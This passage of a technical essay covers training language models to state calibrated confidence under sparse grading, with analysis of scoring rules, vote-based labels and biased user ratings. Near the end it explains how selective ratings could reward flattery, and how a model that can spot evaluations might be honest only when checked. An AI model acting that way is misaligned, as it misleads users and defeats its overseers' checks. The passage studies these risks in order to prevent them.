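| Correct answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
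| Correct answers for a chosen 20%, only the most reliable votes for the rest | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding correct answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference. Each correct answer fixed the label only for its own problem, so on average the update was one fifth correct answers and four fifths votes. If each correction had counted five times, the correct answers would also have made up for errors in the votes on the other problems.

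The votes harmed training. When the model settled on a wrong answer, training made that answer more common, which made the next vote more likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training became stable when Wang and colleagues removed the wrong votes. Training only on the labelled problems, the simplest of the three methods, also worked better than adding votes for all the others, even though that used five times as many problems.

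The most successful method trained two small classifiers. One estimated whether the vote was right, from features such as how much the answers agreed and how long they were. The other estimated how much the correct answer would change the update if the vote was wrong. The method kept the votes that looked most reliable, requested labels for the doubtful problems where they would matter most, and dropped the rest. Part of the gain came from dropping bad votes. Choosing which doubtful problems to label also helped, since labeling them at random worked less well. The smallest model did as well with labels for 40% of the problems as with labels for all of them.

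This selection was far from uniform, and the method did not weight the labels to correct for it. That probably matters less in maths than it would for confidence reports. Every maths problem has a correct answer, and learning to solve one rarely requires getting another wrong, so labels are most useful where the model makes mistakes. A model that has to report probabilities also learns from the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data. Collecting labels mainly where it is wrong could make it underconfident about similar problems, unless it also has access to the features used to select them.

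### Training stated confidence when people grade only some answers

Damani and colleagues' reward gives a model 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss of its stated confidence. Both parts require checking whether the answer is right. If people grade a random share c of the answers and the rest earn zero, the expected reward for honestly reporting a chance p of being right falls from p² to cp². The model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is.

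Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another common proper rule, can reward deliberately wrong answers because its penalty has no limit. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, gets 0, which beats any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Random checks multiply all these rewards by the same number, so they don't change which answer has the higher expected reward.

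#### A weight hidden in the algorithm

When a model chooses from a list of options, developers can use its probabilities directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of y_a − q_a, where a is the option the model picks, q_a is the probability it gave that option, and y_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The basic reinforcement learning update multiplies this reward by the gradient of log q_a, which equals ∇q_a/q_a. The expected update is therefore

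sum over a of q_a × (y_a − q_a) × ∇q_a/q_a
= sum over a of (y_a − q_a)∇q_a
= −½∇[sum over a of (q_a − y_a)²].

The last line is minus half the gradient of the Brier loss summed over all the options. The sign is negative because training raises the reward, which lowers the loss. The division by q_a is an inverse-probability weight. Training reveals whether an option is right only if the model picks it, which happens with probability q_a, so the weight corrects for the model's own selection.

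Without the subtraction, the expected reward is the probability of the right option. *SanSi* (2026) explains that this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so training improves the model's choice but not its probability. *SanSi* reports calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 in three training runs with the subtraction. Ordinary supervised training, which uses the correct label for every question, gave 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079, with similar accuracy. Supervised training should reach the same optimum with less noise, so three runs are too few to conclude that reinforcement learning is better.

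The hidden weight also needs positivity (a nonzero chance of picking each option), since a model can't learn about an option it never picks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that writes its confidence as text learns only from the values it writes. Sparse checks make this worse because people grade only some of those answers. If a model reports 60% for one answer in 200, then 10,000 answers will include about 50 at 60%, and people who check 5% of answers will grade about two or three of those.

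Developers can add a bonus for reporting more varied probabilities, as *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The bonus needs no human grade, so it keeps its full strength when grading is rare. Reporting 0.72 instead of an honest 0.70 adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss if people grade every answer, but only 0.00002 if they grade one in twenty. Even a tiny bonus could outweigh that added loss. Developers would have to shrink the bonus along with the grading rate or apply it only to graded answers.

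Rewarding the model for being certain is even riskier. *DE-Venus* (2026) covers several such methods, which need no labels, and warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

#### How many graded answers are enough

Damani and colleagues' main experiments graded every training answer automatically, so they don't show how calibration changes with the share of answers graded. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, varied the number of graded questions from 1,000 to more than 560,000, drawn at random, but used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. They left each model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on to estimate, before the model answered, how likely it was to be right. Training minimized the squared difference between that estimate and the share of the model's sampled answers that were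 right.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on 1,000 graded questions gave an AUROC of 0.734, and training on the full graded set gave 0.862. Ni and colleagues closed most of this gap by adding a first stage that needed no grading. They asked the model each question 20 times and trained the add-on to predict how often the answers agreed. Training on 1,000 graded questions after this stage gave an AUROC of 0.844 and a calibration error of 0.05, compared with a calibration error of 0.15 for training on the 1,000 grades alone.

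Agreement did not reliably predict correctness on some questions. On one set that required combining facts from different articles, the add-on had an AUROC of only 0.54 after the first stage, which trained it to express how consistent the model was. Training on the 1,000 grades raised the AUROC to 0.82, because the add-on learned when consistency was misleading.

We can't assume that reinforcement learning would need as few grades. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, one label also provided more grades than one human check of one answer would, because another language model could use the reference answer to grade all 20 attempts. Training therefore fitted the estimates to that model's grades, including any mistakes.

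### Feedback that nobody samples at random

Companies also get free feedback when users rate answers, but users choose which answers to rate. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of 10,000 answers, and they rate 2% of the answers that satisfy them and 10% of those that don't. The company receives 160 good ratings and 200 bad ones. A model trained to predict these ratings would predict, on average, that users are satisfied with about 44% of answers.

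This is selection by outcome, and it multiplies the odds of satisfaction by one fifth. If the factor were the same for every kind of answer, the probabilities would be wrong but in the right order, so the company could still use them to choose the best answer. But the factor may vary. Suppose 70% of users who get flattering answers are satisfied, and 6% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then 70% of the ratings for flattering answers would be positive, compared with 44% for the better answers, so training would favour flattery.

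Dividing by the overall rating rate doesn't help, because the company would have to know separately how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, which it can't learn from the ratings alone. It could instead ask a random sample of users for a rating. Some would still ignore the request, but the bias would be smaller. If 60% of satisfied users and 75% of dissatisfied users replied, measured satisfaction would be 76% instead of 44%.

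When a model is trained only on questions that a computer can grade, such as maths and programming problems, the check probability is 1 for those questions and 0 for all others. No weighting of the graded questions can make up for the ungraded ones, such as essays and requests for personal advice. How the model behaves on those depends on how well its training generalizes.

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't take this for granted. They trained a model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward on one kind of factual question and tested it on six other question sets. Its average calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46. Training with the Brier reward instead reduced the error to 0.21, which was still seven times the error on the kind of question used in training. They could measure this because the other sets also had reference answers, which many real requests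 lack.

Even when a computer can grade answers, the grading may not reward exactly what people want. Damani and colleagues' grader for the factual questions required an exact match with the reference text, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. Under that reward, an honest confidence is the chance of matching the text, which can be lower than the chance of being right.

The forecaster must not know which predictions will be checked. A model that can tell evaluations from ordinary use violates this condition and can limit its honesty to evaluations. This can happen without a plan to deceive. If only neatly formatted exam questions affect the updates, training can improve confidence reports on those questions and leave the rest unchanged. Developers can reduce the risk by drawing their checks at random from real conversations, with users' permission, after the model has answered.
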